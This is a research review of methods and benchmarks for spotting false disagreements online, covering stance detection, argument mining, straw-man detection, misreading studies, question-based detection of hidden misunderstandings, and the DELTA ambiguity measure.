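The evidence for this is weak. It consists of 30 decisions, and GPT-4 marked all of them, including its own. The marks also depended on whether the judge had put its answer in the required format, so a low mark may reflect bad formatting. No person independently recorded whether the debaters agreed. There was little to record, because the debaters were programs with no views outside the transcript, and in the published debate one openly agrees with the other in its first turn. False disagreements are hard to find because what people say can differ from what they think, which could not happen with these programs.

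Without the judge, the moderator closed the first debate after the models had covered six of the seven themes that the real experts had identified; with it, the debate continued and covered the seventh. This compares only two debates, but it suggests that such a judge can tell when a discussion is incomplete, which is a different skill from telling whether two people hold the same position.

### Finding the arguments in a comment

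*Argument mining* means finding the claims and reasons in a text and working out how they support or attack one another. If a program could list the claims that each person accepts and rejects, it could compare the lists and ignore the tone.

Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Argument Mining*, divide the work into three steps. They start with a topic, such as legal abortion, and a fixed list of arguments about it, such as "Abortion is a woman's right" and "Abortion kills a life". For each comment and each argument on the list, a program has to:

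1. decide whether the comment uses the argument at all
2. find the passage that uses it
3. decide whether the comment supports the argument or attacks it

They tested four models from 2024 on more than 2,000 comments from two debate websites. The comments covered abortion, gay rights, gay marriage, marijuana, the Obama presidency and the words "under God" in the American Pledge of Allegiance. The first step was harder than the third. Without task-specific training, the best macro-F1 for deciding whether a comment used an argument was 0.73 across all six topics. A small Llama model trained on the task scored 0.76. Abortion was one of the easier topics, and GPT-4o scored 0.81 on it without worked examples.

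For the second step, they measured how many words the model's passage shared, in order, with the one annotators had marked. The trained Llama model again scored best, at 0.54 out of 1. The measure understates how well the models did, because a comment can make the same point twice. In one case, the annotators marked a sentence saying that it isn't our job to tell people what to do, and the model chose one saying that love is equal whoever the couple are. Both express the argument that gay people should have the same rights as everyone else, but the score was 0.08.

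On the third step, GPT-4o scored 0.95. That score covers only gay marriage and "under God", because annotators had not recorded support and attack for abortion. When the models also had to classify the support or attack as explicit or implicit, the best score fell to 0.59. This drop matters because people often leave their positions implicit when they argue.

Guida and colleagues found that about 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's mistakes in the first step came from detecting an argument that was not there. For arguments against abortion, the share was 92%. Angry language often triggered these mistakes. For example, Gemini classified a comment demanding that women who have abortions be sterilised as using the argument that unwanted babies are ill-treated or never adopted. It also made more mistakes on longer comments. It would therefore be poorly suited to arguments about bitter subjects in which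 people write long comments.

Small error rates add up when a program has to compare whole lists. The abortion list has 15 entries, counting an "others" entry on each side. If a model judged each entry correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get one person's complete list right in 46% of cases (0.95 to the power of 15) and both people's lists right in 21%. Most of the errors would be harmless if the program compared only the few arguments that matter to the dispute, but it would have to identify them.

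Argument mining has the same problem as stance detection. B's posts never mention licences, so even an accurate program would find no claim on which both A and B had taken a position. It would also find no contradiction between them, which may be the better clue. If two people argue as opponents but neither supports a claim that the other attacks, either they haven't stated their real difference or they don't have one.

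### Recognising one position in two wordings

A fixed list only works if somebody has written a good one. Otherwise, a program has to recognise when two differently worded arguments make the same point. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this among its 46 tasks, which are built from 33 existing collections. The model reads two arguments and picks one of four labels for how similar they are.

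GPT-4.1, the strongest of the 11 models overall, scored a macro-F1 of 0.441 at judging whether two arguments are alike, without training on the task. Mistral-22b, a smaller model, had the best score, 0.636, after Ajjour and colleagues trained it on examples of the task. Training it instead on the other 45 tasks, which included finding claims, judging quality and classifying stance, helped little, and it scored only 0.468.

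GPT-4.1's average over all 46 tasks was higher, at 0.633 when the prompt contained examples, but its score for writing arguments raised that average. Ajjour and colleagues grouped the tasks into five skills and averaged the five scores. They scored writing by how closely the model's text resembled a reference text, and even the weakest models got about 0.8. Without that skill, GPT-4.1's average is 0.57. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

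Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 short opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website where users sort arguments into those for and against a claim. They had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion five times, in about 100 words, in the style of five Reddit comments on a similar theme. This produced 3,810 texts, each with a known source opinion. People who checked 100 of the texts rated their faithfulness to the original 4.9 out of 5 on average.

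Nie and colleagues made three tasks from these texts, each with 500 test items, and gave them to 12 models and to people.

| Task | Best model | Model accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a text to its source opinion | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Decide which side most of a passage supports | GPT-4o | 76.4% | 85.6% |

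The counting task comes closest to the problem of detecting false disagreement, because a passage may repeat the same opinion in different words. On the 47 items that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% too low. The models were treating new wording as a new opinion. A program that does this would conclude that two people want different things when they want the same thing but word it differently. People also scored low, so it is often unclear where one opinion ends and the next begins. On average, GPT-4o-mini's counts were slightly closer to the reference than people's, but they were exactly right less often.

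In the matching task, models seldom chose an opinion from the wrong side of the debate, but they confused similar opinions, such as the claims that trophy hunting helps conservation and that it benefits local communities. That distinction would matter if two hunters were arguing about where the money from hunting should go. In the third task, concessions misled the models. Of 34 passages that all of them misjudged, 20 conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. Some, for example, admitted that cannabis carries health risks, then argued for legalising it. Such concessions reveal possible agreement between opponents, so a program that mistakes a concession for the conclusion will misjudge the comments that matter for detecting agreement.

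GPT-4o wrote every text from one stated opinion, which makes the matching task easier than interpreting what real people write, since they may not have settled on an opinion or may express several at once. The models here also date from 2025 or earlier.

### What knowledge of the users adds

Knowing something about a comment's author may help when the comment is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues' comparison gives some support for this. StanceRel, which had a map of who replies to whom, beat RoBERTa, which had only the text, by about 4 points of macro-F1. With just 1,000 training pairs each, StanceRel scored 71.7 and RoBERTa 29.5. The Qwen models did better still without a map, so much of the map's benefit may have come from making up for a weaker understanding of the text.

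The map also has to include the people being classified, which rules out newcomers. A system that learns who usually agrees with whom may expect allies to agree and opponents to disagree. This guess is sensible on average, but it will tend to fail when two allies quarrel over a misunderstanding or two opponents turn out to share a position.

*ControBench* (Ta, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection, contains 26,525 interactions among 7,370 Reddit users discussing Donald Trump, abortion and religion. Each reply comes with the comment it answers. The users' labels come from their flairs, short tags that people on some Reddit forums attach to their own names to show where they stand. Because annotators don't have to guess users' sides from their replies, one source of error disappears.

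Ta and colleagues also measured how much people interact with their own side, using a score called adjusted homophily. The score is 1 if people interact only with those who share their label, around 0 if labels make no difference, and negative if people mostly interact across sides. It was −0.77 for Trump, 0.06 for abortion and 0.04 for religion. On Trump, a reply is therefore a strong hint that the two people are on opposite sides. On abortion and religion, people reply to their own side about as often as chance would predict, so a reply gives almost no hint about whether they share a side.

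This makes the abortion and religion discussions a good place to look for false disagreements. A hostile reply between two people with the same flair may be one, and a program could collect these replies without interpreting anyone's position. But a flair only shows which side a person is on. Two people who both call themselves pro-life may really disagree about whether the law should make an exception for rape, and two people with opposite flairs may agree that it should.

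### Combining the tasks

The combination that comes nearest to detecting shared positions uses reply labels to find people who are arguing as opponents, then argument mining and stance detection to compare what they want. For two disputants A and B and a precise claim *c*, a program would flag a false disagreement when

reply label = disagree, and stance of A on *c* = stance of B on *c* ≠ neutral

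The claim has to be one that the two are arguing about, and argument mining would have to supply it. The published scores allow a rough guess at how often every step would succeed. Take 86% for the reply label, 85% for matching each person's words to the right claim, and 95% for deciding whether each supports or attacks it:

0.86 × 0.85² × 0.95² ≈ 0.56

These figures come from different collections, and the calculation uses an F1 score, 0.95, in place of accuracy. Better models should raise the result, but real arguments would lower it, because the matching score comes from texts that GPT-4o wrote to express a single opinion. The calculation also assumes that both people have mentioned the claim, so the rule would miss A and B. A looser rule could flag opponents whenever the program finds no claim that one supports and the other attacks. That would catch A and B, but it would also flag many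 people who really disagree and have not yet explained why.

The published scores from DEBAGREEMENT, CARE, Guida and colleagues, ArgBench and PERSPECTRA each cover one or more of these steps separately, but none covers the whole sequence. ControBench has the most suitable data, because it links replies to something the users declared about themselves. To test the whole sequence properly, researchers would also have to ask both people in each pair whether they agree with the precise claim.

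## Spotting when one side misstates the other

If one person never mentions the claim, a program could instead look at what each person says the other wants. When B complained about losing the app that reads letters aloud, B was describing what B thought A planned. A program that detected that A had not proposed this would have found the misunderstanding without needing B's view of licences.

Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, define a *straw man* as replacing an opponent's claim with a similar one and refuting that instead. According to *Interpreting Straw Man Argumentation* (2017), people do this by misquoting, misreporting or taking words out of context. The term usually implies that the speaker is trying to make the opponent easier to attack. People can also misstate a position by mistake, but the motive matters little here, because deliberate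 and accidental misstatements can both cause a false disagreement.

A detector has three jobs:

1. Recover what the first person claimed, including any conditions.
2. Recover what the second person ascribes to the first, which the reply may only imply.
3. Judge whether the difference matters. One test is whether the second person's objection still works against the original claim.

### A protest in a forum thread

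*Topic Independent Identification of Agreement and Disagreement in Social Media Dialogue* (Misra and Walker, 2017) includes an exchange about evolution from the debate site 4forums.com. One poster asks the other to argue against "what I said, not what you think I said". The poster explains that someone else had called evolution a tautology, a statement true by definition, in post 30, while they had said only that Darwin preferred a tautology to the phrase "Natural Selection". The poster suggests that the opponent has mixed up two people.

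On this account, the original claim is about Darwin's wording, probably his use of "survival of the fittest", which some critics call circular. The attributed claim is that the theory itself is empty. A person can think Darwin chose a bad phrase and still accept evolution. Evidence that evolution makes testable predictions would answer post 30 but not this poster.

A program that saw only this exchange, the protest and the reply, would have to rely on the poster's account for the first two jobs. To check that account, it would need to see the earlier posts and know who wrote them. The reply doesn't help, because the opponent neither accepts nor disputes the correction and instead asks what to call someone who debates scientific theories without understanding them. Misra and Walker correctly list the exchange as a disagreement, but that label doesn't reveal the mix-up.

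Searching for phrases like "that's not what I said" would be an easy way to find threads where one side misstates the other, but it would miss people who didn't notice the misstatement or didn't bother to object. It would also pick up people who did make the claim and now want to back away from it.

### How people misread comments and opponents

Only a comment's writer knows for certain what it was meant to do, so Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, asked writers directly. They looked for conversations on public Facebook pages in which one person commented, a second replied, and the first responded. They surveyed 9,174 people about an opening comment they had written and 7,129 about an opening comment they had replied to. Each person rated, from 1 to 5, how much the comment was meant to share a fact, share an opinion, ask for facts, ask for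 opinions, or make a joke.

Repliers saw more opinion in comments than writers reported. After adjusting for age and gender, the average rating for sharing an opinion was 3.8 among repliers and 3.4 among writers. Repliers did not overestimate fact-sharing in the same way. Writers who meant to state a fact were slightly more likely to use phrases such as "in fact", but repliers were no more likely to read comments with those phrases as factual.

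These averages do not measure how often readers misread writers. Too few people responded for Chang and colleagues to question both sides of the same conversation, so the two groups described different comments. The gap of 0.4 could come from many small misreadings or a few large ones, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the average.

Chang and colleagues also used a trained classifier to estimate how likely repliers were to read a comment as an opinion when its writer meant to share a fact. The more strongly it predicted this misreading, the more uncivil the later conversation tended to be, even after they controlled for the tone of the first two comments. A one-standard-deviation increase in the prediction went with a 0.30-standard-deviation increase in incivility. When six people labelled 330 comments instead, the difference was small, with a median incivility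 score of 0.09 after comments they took for opinions and 0.07 after those they took for facts. The link may not be causal, since a fact about a bitter subject may both look like an opinion and attract abuse.

The finding still suggests how a misattribution can start. Suppose someone writes that a bill would require licences only for training runs above a certain cost. A reader who takes this as support for the bill has attributed to the writer a position the comment did not express.

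People also find it hard to state an opponent's case even when they try. In *The straw man effect* (2022), American partisans could earn a reward by accurately describing the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the 2010 health insurance law. They had limited success imitating the other side's arguments and telling genuine arguments from imitations. More politically sophisticated people described their own side better, but not their opponents'.

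The imitations were also less extreme than the real arguments, which is surprising because people often overestimate the other party's extremism. People may exaggerate their opponents' conclusions but still be unable to give reasons as strong as their opponents' own. A detector that looked only for exaggeration would therefore miss replies that make the other side's case sound weaker or milder than it is.

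Bystanders reading an argument can also miss a straw man. The experiment in *Fallacies and biases* tested how well people remembered political arguments containing straw men, how they rated those arguments and whether they could identify the fallacy. Its results suggest that evaluating an argument and identifying a fallacy in it are separate abilities, so a reader's opinion of a reply is a poor guide to whether it misstates someone's position.

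### Scores on the straw man

Researchers who build collections of fallacies or propaganda techniques often leave out the straw man or merge it with something else. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (2025) describes a contest on US presidential debates that covered six fallacies but not the straw man. Da San Martino and colleagues labeled straw men in news articles, but found so few that they combined them with two other ways of changing the subject, so their contest had no separate score for the straw man.

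Two collections from 2026 label the straw man separately. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 techniques in Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) reports on a contest to find 20 fallacies in Italian tweets about migration, climate change and public health. *TiGRO at FadeIT* (Atzeni, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came first in that contest at labelling whole posts. The table gives the straw-man scores of models trained on each collection.

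| Collection | Straw men in training data | Straw men in test data | F1 on straw man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian parliament | 42 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Polish parliament | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| Russian Telegram posts | 61 | 10 | 0 |
| Italian tweets | 58 | not reported | 0 |

The Italian winner scored 0.56 when Atzeni and colleagues pooled all 20 fallacies, because the common ones largely determine the pooled score. It scored 0.71 on loaded language, which a single word such as "invasion" can reveal.

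The test sets contain too few straw men for precise scores. For example, the Bulgarian model's F1 of 0.29 on ten cases could mean that it flagged four sentences and two were right. If three had been right, its F1 would have been 0.43.

The more important weakness is that the models lacked the evidence they needed. Piskorski and colleagues explain that straw men often distort a position only slightly, late in a long exchange, so a reader has to remember what the opponent said earlier. Yet their models classified one sentence at a time, and the Italian contestants had to work from a single tweet. Both sets of models could check for a misstatement only if the text happened to repeat the original claim, so their scores are little guide to how well a program that reads a whole thread would do.

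They also provide little evidence about the best current language models. Piskorski and colleagues tested five general-purpose models, all now old, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested them only on spotting a broader group of "distraction" techniques, which includes misstating an opponent's view, appeals to pity and two ways of changing the subject. F1 for that group ranged from 0.08 to 0.28.

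Annotators disagree over fallacies as well. On the Italian tweets, agreement was 0.62 on the location of fallacies and 0.54 on their type, on scales where 1 is perfect. Da San Martino and colleagues report an average of about 0.6 for their articles. These figures cover all the techniques together, so none of them measures agreement on straw men alone.

An Italian tweet that Atzeni and colleagues reproduce shows why people might disagree about whether someone has misstated an opponent's view. The writer reports that a politician wants to distribute vaccines "also based on regional GDP", concludes that she thinks richer regions deserve more protection than poorer ones, and asks whether the next idea will be to vaccinate white people but not black people. The question is clearly unfair. The conclusion is harder to judge, because sending more vaccine to regions with more output would protect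 richer regions better, whatever the politician's reasons. Some readers will call it a distortion and others a consequence she has to accept. Ramponi and Tonelli kept both annotators' labels for every tweet and treated them as equally valid.

### Fair and unfair restatements

A person who writes "so you're saying that..." may go on to summarise an opponent's view fairly or to distort it, which is the straw man fallacy. A detector has to tell these apart, and existing benchmarks may not test that ability. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, studied eight other fallacies, each of which resembles a sound way of arguing. For instance, citing a talk-show host on the climate is a fallacious appeal to authority, but citing a climatologist is reasonable. Two annotators checked 183 non-fallacious texts from four benchmarks and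 found only three that contained a sound argument resembling one of the fallacies.

Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing examples, then tested a classifier trained on the CoCoLoFa benchmark. The classifier wrongly flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own non-fallacious comments as fallacious, compared with 58.9% of the new sound arguments.

To check whether text written by a model is simply harder to classify, Singh and colleagues also had Gemini write arguments on the same topics using a different pattern of reasoning from the original fallacy. The classifier labelled these by their new pattern 85.9% of the time and as the original fallacy only 0.4% of the time. It had learned to recognise patterns of argument rather than their misuse. Three language models not trained on the benchmarks made the same kind of mistake.

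A straw-man detector could fail in the same way by mistaking fair restatements for distortions. At the same 58.9% rate, it would wrongly flag about 59 of every 100 fair paraphrases. Nobody knows whether that rate would carry over, so a test of such a detector should include many fair paraphrases.

In a related test, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examines whether models can tell if a citation bears on the point that a legal text uses it to support. The researchers made the wrong examples by altering correct citations, so they knew which label each should have. Human annotators chose the expected label only 88% of the time on one collection and 84% on the other, even though the sources were written documents that anyone can consult. Judging whether someone has misstated a casual remark in a comment thread should be harder.

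A model that summarises a thread has the same three jobs, and it can also misstate a view itself. For example, it could adopt a distorted version of someone's view because other people repeat it more often than the original. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested a related weakness. They chose factual questions that a model answered correctly even after seeing a bare false claim, then gave it up to three fallacious arguments for a wrong answer. Against straw men, Llama 3.1 405B avoided the wrong answer 57% of the time, compared with an average of 77% across ten fallacies. On one set of questions, the rate against straw men ranged from 22% for the smallest Llama model to 86% for DeepSeek-V3.

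The experiment is only weak evidence about summaries, because its models date from 2025 or earlier and giving up a correct fact is not the same as misreporting what a participant thinks. Summaries can also omit minority views rather than misstate them.

### Views ascribed to people who are absent

A misstatement is easiest to check when the text includes the original words. In one example from Da San Martino and colleagues, a writer quotes someone named Allen advising people to take something "seriously, but with a large grain of salt", and calls this a nuanced way of saying "Don't believe it". Readers can compare the two versions, even if they disagree about whether the difference matters.

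Now suppose B writes, "The AI safety crowd wants to take everyone's chatbots away." There is no statement to compare this with, so to check it a program would need to know who belongs to the crowd, how many of them must hold the view for the sentence to be true, and what they say when asked. It would prove little to find one person who holds the view, since B may have picked the least reasonable opponent, or to find nobody in the thread who does. The best evidence would be a survey that asked a fair sample of the group a precise question.

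This limits annotators too. Da San Martino and colleagues included only techniques that annotators could judge without looking up outside information. Annotators can do that for Allen, whose words are in the text, but when a writer criticises an absent group without quoting it, they have to rely on their own idea of what the group thinks. *The straw man effect* suggests that such ideas are unreliable when the group is on the other political side.

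A claim about a group is easier to check when a member of that group is in the conversation. If B tells A that "you people" want to ban chatbots, a program can ask A whether A wants that. If A says no, that shows B misjudged A, but not that B is wrong about the rest of the group.

### Asking the person whose view it is

In all of these benchmarks, people other than the one whose view was restated decided which texts contained straw men. Chang and colleagues did ask writers about their own comments, but about each comment's purpose rather than the position it expressed. They trained one classifier on repliers' readings and another on writers' own accounts, then tested both on what writers said they had intended. The classifier trained on repliers' readings scored 3.4% lower on average. This loss is modest, but asking what a comment was for is simpler than asking exactly what its writer wants.

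A direct test would show earlier writers the views that replies attribute to them, without the replies' angry wording. Each writer would say whether the view was theirs and, if not, what they would change. Researchers would mix in fair paraphrases, then use the writers' answers to measure the precision and recall of a detector that had read only the thread.

Researchers should also check the writers' answers against their original comments. Stevens (2021) argues in *Fooling the victim* that people can fall for straw men of their own positions, especially if they lack the concepts to express their view or have forgotten some of their reasons for it. Writers may also disown a claim because it now looks foolish. If A had written "ban all chatbots" and later denied wanting that, the comment would be evidence against the denial. But A wrote "paused", which leaves open what should stop, so A's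 own explanation is the best evidence of what A meant.

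## Finding differences of meaning that a transcript does not show

If only A can say what A meant by "paused", a program might do better to question A and B than to reread their thread. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Illusion of Alignment* on the reverse problem, where people seem to agree but don't. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch, a programming toolkit, before debugging a client's code. The engineer says yes and studies PyTorch, the modern version, but the client's code uses an old version written for the language Lua.

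Nothing in that conversation sounds like a quarrel, so a program that looks for contradiction or hesitation would find neither. Asking the two whether they disagree wouldn't help, because neither knows that they do. But asking each of them separately which Torch they had in mind would expose the problem at once.

### Planting the misunderstandings

Ordinary transcripts don't come with a list of the misunderstandings in them, which makes it hard to score a detector. Liu, Luo and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 invent the misunderstandings first and write the conversations around them, in two stages:

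1. From the title and abstract of a real academic paper, GPT-5.4 makes up a work meeting between two colleagues. Each has a role that the other knows about, and private goals and assumptions that neither mentions. It also makes up two to four points on which the colleagues will seem to agree but will understand different things, and explains why nobody would notice.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the whole conversation, including what each person thinks at every turn. The spoken lines have to touch on every planted point without spelling out either person's interpretation.

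GPT-5.4 also graded the result of each stage, and the researchers discarded a dialogue if a second attempt still did not get full marks. This left 1,620 dialogues, 300 of which they set aside for testing. Two doctoral students graded 60 of the test dialogues, giving them an average of 2.39 out of 3 for sounding natural and 2.45 out of 3 for keeping the misunderstanding hidden, so some dialogues sound a little artificial or partly reveal the misunderstanding.

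In one dialogue, Nina manages a product that looks for insider trading, and Leo is its data scientist. Analysts have complained that its alerts are repetitive. Nina and Leo agree to "refresh the graph", the program's map of who is connected to which trades, and to check the result on the last two weeks of data. Nina thinks this means running the existing program again on recent data, while Leo thinks it means changing how the program draws the connections. They also mean different two-week periods, because Nina goes by the date the data arrived and Leo by the date of the trades.

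### Turning answers into evidence

The detector reads the transcript and the two public roles, then writes multiple-choice questions with two to four options each. Both participants answer separately. If they choose different options, the question has exposed a difference between them, and no model has to judge whether they disagree.

In the benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash plays each participant, with that person's private goals, assumptions and thoughts in its prompt. GPT-5.4 then checks each question the pair answered differently. It rejects a question if the answers differ only because of bad wording, if the pair had already brought up the difference in the meeting, or if an earlier question had revealed the same difference. It matches the remaining questions to the planted points.

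Precision is the number of questions that hit a planted point, divided by that number plus the number of failed questions. A question fails if GPT-5.4 rejects it or if both participants choose the same option. Recall is the share of planted points that the questions hit. Questions that expose a difference nobody planted count toward neither score.

For Nina and Leo, a model that the researchers had trained for the task wrote five questions. Four found the four planted points and the fifth repeated one, for a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. GPT-5.4 wrote twelve questions and scored 0. On six of them, both participants chose the same option. Three others concerned planted points that GPT-5.4, which was also the judge, judged to be already clear from the conversation. The last three exposed real differences that had not been planted, so the score understates how well GPT-5.4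 did.

The table gives F1 in percent on all 300 test dialogues. In the first column of scores, the model lists the hidden disagreements it suspects. In the last column, it writes questions after reading the participants' private goals and assumptions.

| Model | Lists disagreements | Writes questions | Writes questions, knowing the private assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 82.0 |
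| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small model | 22.3 | 28.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | not reported | 51.8 | not reported |

All nine models that Liu, Luo and colleagues tested improved when they wrote questions, by an average of 13.5 points. More importantly, an untrained small model that knew the private assumptions beat the best model that didn't by about 24 points. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from missing information rather than weak reasoning, so a better model reading the same transcript can close only part of the gap.

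A model can infer some differences of meaning that a transcript does not show, because roles and phrasing hint at what people assume. Training taught the small model to use these hints. It first learned to imitate GPT-5.4's successful questions from 300 dialogues. Then it wrote five sets of questions for each of 1,200 training dialogues and received the F1 score of each set as a reward. Its small lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The reward and the test score both came from participants simulated by Gemini, so the model may also have learned to ask questions that divide those participants but might not divide real people.

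These scores understate how useful the questions would be in practice, because the participants' answers expose many of the bad ones. The trained model wrote 1,336 questions on the test dialogues. Both participants chose the same option for 234 of them, and a real user could ignore those. GPT-5.4 judged 112 of the remaining 1,102 to be meaningless and the other 90% to reflect a real difference, although 306 of the questions in that 90% repeated an earlier question or raised something the pair had already discussed.

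### Six kinds of misunderstanding

The researchers sorted the planted misunderstandings into six kinds. They sorted 116 differences from a study of real meetings in the same way.

| Kind | What the two people do | Share of planted cases | Share in real meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Use a term in different senses | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Referential | Have different instances in mind | 15.8% | 2.6% |
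| Criterial | Share a goal but judge success by different standards | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Scopal | Draw the boundaries of a task differently | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Presuppositional | Differ over what everyone already knows or has decided | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Procedural | Agree what to do but expect different methods | 13.3% | 20.7% |

Words with two senses account for less than a quarter of either list. To test whether looking for ambiguous words would be enough, Liu, Luo and colleagues had each model pick the four most ambiguous expressions in a dialogue and write questions about them. GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 49.5 to 9.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 43.0 to 39.9. The two models picked the planted expressions about equally often, but GPT-5.4 did much worse because its answer options were often so generic that both people's interpretations fit the same one. A model therefore has to identify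 the word causing the misunderstanding and also write options that separate the things these two people could mean by it.

### Eighteen real meetings

To test this on people, the researchers recorded and transcribed 18 working meetings among 43 colleagues, averaging 35 minutes each. Three models wrote questions from the transcripts alone, without being told the participants' roles. The participants answered all the questions separately, without knowing which model had written them. They then saw which questions they had answered differently and marked whether each one revealed a genuine hidden disagreement.

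The table shows how many genuine hidden disagreements the models found per meeting, depending on how many participants had to confirm one.

| Who had to call it genuine | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| A majority | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Everybody | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

Liu, Luo and colleagues prefer the most lenient rule because perhaps only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognise the difference. This is reasonable, but the rule also counts every case in which one person mistakenly saw a difference. People who have just seen that their colleagues chose another option have some reason to believe that the difference is real. A few decoy questions, on which any split would be accidental, would have shown how often people made this mistake.

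Even under the strictest rule, there was more than one hidden disagreement per meeting, among people who were already working together. The trained model also kept its lead under all three rules, so its skill was not limited to simulated participants. The researchers did not follow the projects afterwards, so the study does not show how much the differences mattered.

### What carries over to hostile arguments

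A question-writer could ask A and B whether a "pause" would stop only giant training runs that start without a licence, or the sale of existing products as well. A and B would choose differently, as the lead and the engineer would have. This would show that they were using the word differently, but not that they agreed. To establish agreement, the program would also have to ask each of them whether giant runs should need a licence and whether existing products should stay on sale. When a false disagreement arises from wording, people give different answers about meaning but the same answers about policy.

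*Illusion of Alignment* supports only the part about splitting. Its benchmark gave a model points for finding questions that two people answer differently, but did not test whether matching answers prove agreement. One of its dialogues suggests that they often don't. A researcher and a strategist at an investment firm agree to run an "internal pilot". She means a simulated portfolio, and he means a real one that the firm funds. GPT-5.4 asked about the phrase, but one of its options mentioned "a seeded model portfolio or shadow strategy", which fits both interpretations. Both participants chose that option, so a program looking for agreement would have wrongly reported that they agreed.

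As with detectors that compare stances, false alarms make a match weaker evidence that two people agree. Suppose again that 10% of arguments are false disagreements, and that the two people in them choose the same option 95% of the time. About 30% of matches would then be false disagreements if the options are so broad that real opponents also match 25% of the time, and about 68% would be if real opponents match only 5% of the time. Researchers could estimate how often real opponents match on a question by first asking it of people known to be on opposite sides.

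People in online arguments also differ from the colleagues in the 18 meetings in their willingness to answer. The colleagues wanted their projects to succeed, so they had a reason to reveal a misunderstanding. Someone who has been insulting a stranger may prefer not to discover that they agree, and may also guess which option the other side would choose and avoid it. Separate, neutrally worded questions would reduce this problem, but probably not remove it.

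It is easier to work out what to ask people in a hostile argument than in a friendly meeting, where they give no sign that anything is wrong. A program can use a complaint like B's about the app to decide what to ask A.

Liu, Luo and colleagues advise against using their method on people who haven't consented, and against writing questions that create a false difference. When the people are opponents in an argument, the more tempting misuse would be to create false agreement by writing options so bland that everyone chooses the same one.

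### Testing a sentence against cases

People can also reveal what they take a sentence to mean by applying it to concrete cases, so that nobody has to define a word. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn this into a score called DELTA, which measures how ambiguous a rule or proposal is. They take a set of cases and a varied group of raters. For each case, every rater answers two questions: does the text permit this, and does the text prohibit it? With yes as 1 and no as 0, a rater's judgement of a case is

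x = (permits + (1 − prohibits)) / 2

This is 1 if the rater thinks that the text permits the case, 0 if the rater thinks that the text prohibits it, and 0.5 if the rater answers no to both questions. If *m* is the average of *x* over all raters, the disagreement about the case is

d = 4 × m × (1 − m)

The DELTA score is the average of *d* over all the cases. It runs from 0, when the raters all reach the same clear verdict on every case, to 1, when the verdicts are evenly balanced on every case.

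Suppose that four people apply "AI development should be paused" to two cases. In the first, a company starts a giant training run without permission. All four say that the sentence prohibits this, so *m* is 0 and *d* is 0. In the other, a company keeps selling an app that reads letters aloud:

| Rater | Does the sentence permit it? | Does it prohibit it? | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
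| 2 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.5 |

Here *m* is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625, and *d* is 4 × 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.94. The DELTA score is the average of 0 and 0.94, or 0.47. Dong and colleagues show that *d* splits exactly into two parts. In this example, 0.25 comes from rater 4, who can't tell what the sentence implies, and 0.69 comes from differences between raters.

The case-by-case numbers are more useful for an argument than the average because they show that the four people agree about training runs but disagree about existing products. The average also depends on who chose the cases, since a list of only training runs would have scored 0. Dong and colleagues say the scores are only useful for comparing texts that the same raters have applied to the same cases.

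### When models play the raters

Finding enough raters is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version that uses only language models. GPT-5 writes cases that comply with one proposal but violate a similar one, and it invents pairs of raters with opposing interests. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers as each rater.

To check this version against people, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech, from a ban on threats of violence to the statement that the university "affirms its commitment to truth". Thirty American adults, equally divided among Democrats, Republicans and independents, applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. They were told to apply the policy as a referee would and to ignore their own opinions. The simulated raters' ranking of the policies correlated moderately with the human ranking (0.48), but 20 policies on one subject are too few to estimate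 the correlation precisely.

Asking a model directly to rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 produced a ranking much less like the human one. The ranking did not improve when the model was asked to imagine concrete situations and estimate how much people with different views would disagree about them.

Direct ratings did even worse on 20 statements about Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, which the researchers had written to make such ratings inaccurate. Ten sounded vague, but the simulated raters applied them the same way. The other ten sounded precise but relied on terms that the raters interpreted differently. DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding statements as the least ambiguous, as the researchers had intended, while the direct ratings put the 20 in almost the reverse order.

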